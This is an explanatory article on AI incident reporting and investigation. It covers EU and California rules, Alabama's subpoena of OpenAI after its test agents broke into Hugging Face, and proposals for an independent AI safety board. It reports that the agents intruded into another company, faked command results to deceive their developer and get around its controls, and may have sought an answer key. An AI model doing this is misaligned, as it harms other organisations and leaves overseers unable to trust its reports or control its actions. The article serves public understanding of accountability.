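Article 73 was due to take effect in August 2026, and the European Commission published draft guidance on it in September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. The EU then amended the Act, and the amendments entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for the high-risk rules as December 2, 2027, for most systems and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so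 it applies to hardly anything until those rules take effect.

The code of practice is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognized way to meet their duties under Article 55. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it.

None of these rules requires a developer to state a cause before it knows one. Under Article 73, a company can file an incomplete report and finish it later. Until it has told the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could spoil a later investigation of the cause. This is useful because engineers naturally want to undo the last change as soon as something goes wrong. Companies that signed the code send a first report, an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report analyzing the cause within 60 days of resolving it. A report under SB 53 needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies,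 and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

The developer's opinion about the cause still matters because it can determine when the time limit starts. Under the code, the limit runs from the moment a developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident on July 20, so the code's five-day limit for serious cyberattacks would have ended on July 25. A faster investigation would have made the deadline earlier, so the rule gives slower investigators more time.

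OpenAI reported the July incident to the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, but commentators disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, consider the incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the EU AI Act required a report. One difficulty is that the Act applies to companies "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", in the wording of Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A few of the agents ran on a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the Act might not cover a break-in by unreleased models alone.

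The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents happened, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It has been able to fine such developers only since August 2, 2026, after the July break-in. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the strictest duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. They have a point, since a deadline only makes a developer give its own account sooner.

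California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers a narrow set of incidents, most of which involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in caused no known injuries, but it might qualify under a category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, because OpenAI's agents faked some command results. The deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and lawyers could dispute both conditions. The false tip in Philadelphia is far below the threshold. California also exempts incident reports from its public records law, so the public will see only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027.

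### Who gets to see the records?

To test a developer's account, somebody else has to examine the evidence behind it.

| Outside check | What it can see | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Hired security firm | Whatever the client shows it, often including raw logs | The developer |
| Independent evaluator, such as METR | Transcripts and staff, within limits the developer accepts | Mainly donors |
| Other developers | Shared indicators of compromise, and their own logs | Each company pays its own staff |
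| State attorney general | Documents that the law allows it to demand | Taxpayers |
| EU AI Office | Reports, and answers to its requests for information | Taxpayers |

A hired firm may see more than any other outsider, but its client usually controls the report. Companies often hire such firms through their lawyers to claim legal privilege, which protects confidential legal advice from disclosure in court. Courts don't always accept this claim. In 2020, a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give the security firm Mandiant's report on a data breach to customers who were suing over the breach.

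Independent evaluators can publish criticism, as the METR and Redwood researchers did, but the developer can limit what they examine. METR's policy is not to take payment from AI companies for evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer's permission to do another evaluation, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism.

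Developers can also check each other. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses. If one company shares a suspicious server address, the others can search their own logs for it, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did when they compared records. However, the companies can keep both such indicators and the results private. They are also poor judges of an explanation that benefits the whole industry, such as a claim that foreign rivals are copying their models.

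Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that outside investigators have no standard procedure for getting evidence from a model's owner. They have to negotiate each time, unless they can legally compel the owner to provide it.

### Alabama's demand for OpenAI's records

On August 3, 2026, the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the Hugging Face intrusion. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they asked the company to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the kind of test that led to the intrusion.

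Alabama then issued a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, dated August 20. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) makes 16 demands, which cover much more than the events of July. The state wants the names of everyone involved in the testing and of every employee who raised a concern about the safety of model tests, along with records of any other break-ins by OpenAI's models. OpenAI has to include drafts and earlier versions, which could show how its explanation changed as it learned more. If a document no longer exists, the company has to identify who destroyed it, when and why. Unlike a company blog post, the response must come with a sworn statement from whoever compiled it that it is complete, apart from privileged documents, which OpenAI has to list.

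The legal question is narrower than the demands. Alabama is investigating whether OpenAI broke consumer protection laws, including one on deceptive trade practices (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US state probes OpenAI over rogue AI hack* (2026) calls it the first known state investigation into whether an AI system's attack on another company can violate such laws. Alabama could prove a violation without establishing why the agents attacked, and it could fail to prove one even if OpenAI's safeguards were poor.

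The state isn't a neutral investigator either. It accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight" in its announcement, three weeks before the records were due. All 15 states that signed the letter had Republican attorneys general, according to KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026), and Katherine Robertson, who issued the subpoena as the office's chief counsel, was running for attorney general herself. Outsiders can also settle on an explanation too early. The letter's signatories wrote that the intrusion was meant to steal an answer key, but the METR and Redwood researchers later concluded that the main motive was different.

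KQ2 reported that OpenAI told CNN it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would give the authorities a technical report. Such a report contains the company's conclusions, but Alabama had asked for the documents behind them. On September 16, two days after the deadline, Robertson said the state "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought", according to Knowles (2026), in *Katherine Robertson*. That doesn't show that OpenAI was hiding anything, because companies often negotiate over broad demands. One of Alabama's demands covers "all materials" relating to the unreleased model, which could be read to include its weights.

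Robertson also said the state wanted OpenAI to tell it, "Hey, here's what we did wrong, here's what didn't work." But the state hadn't decided whether to take further legal action, and a company's lawyers are unlikely to encourage that kind of honesty when the answer could become evidence against it. A partner at Troutman Pepper Locke predicts in the law firm's *OpenAI Subpoenaed Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) that Alabama will probably share OpenAI's answer with other states. A coalition of attorneys general had already opened a separate, wider inquiry into OpenAI by June, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

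### Would an air-crash investigator work for AI?

In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) tries to avoid this conflict between learning and blaming. It investigates crashes and recommends changes, but it can't fine anyone or write regulations. Airlines and manufacturers send experts to help, but the board runs the investigation and excludes their lawyers and insurers. Federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, so witnesses have less to fear from speaking openly.

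The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a similar safety board for algorithms about a decade ago, and METR called for independent investigations of root causes after the Hugging Face incident. In 2022 the US government set up a comparable board for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board. It examined a 2023 hack in which intruders linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organizations. Microsoft had published a likely explanation of how the intruders got the key. The board found that the company didn't know how they got it and had left the statement uncorrected for months. Microsoft corrected it in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

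That is good evidence that an outside body can catch a wrong explanation, but AI incidents would be harder to investigate than air crashes. Serious crashes are rare and obvious, while Popchanovska and colleagues had thousands of AI incidents to choose from, so a board would have to decide which ones to investigate. Large airliners must carry flight recorders, but some AI customers pay for services that keep no record of conversations. Developers would also worry about losing trade secrets, though this is probably the easiest problem to solve, since investigators can work on the developer's premises, as the METR and Redwood team did.

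An AI board would also have to work without knowing whether a crime had occurred. The NTSB normally leads crash investigations, but the FBI takes over if the attorney general decides that a crash looks like a deliberate criminal act. After TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in 1996, the two agencies investigated side by side because many people suspected a bomb or a missile. Investigators found traces of explosives on the wreckage. The FBI ended its inquiry after 16 months without evidence of a crime, and in 2000 the NTSB concluded that fuel vapor in a tank had exploded, probably because of a short circuit. An AI board would need a similar arrangement for many cases, with one team looking for an attacker while another tests the system.

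A new board would also need legal protection that the cyber board lacked. The cyber board couldn't compel companies to give evidence, and some of its members worked for other technology companies. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members while they were reviewing Chinese hacks of American telephone companies.
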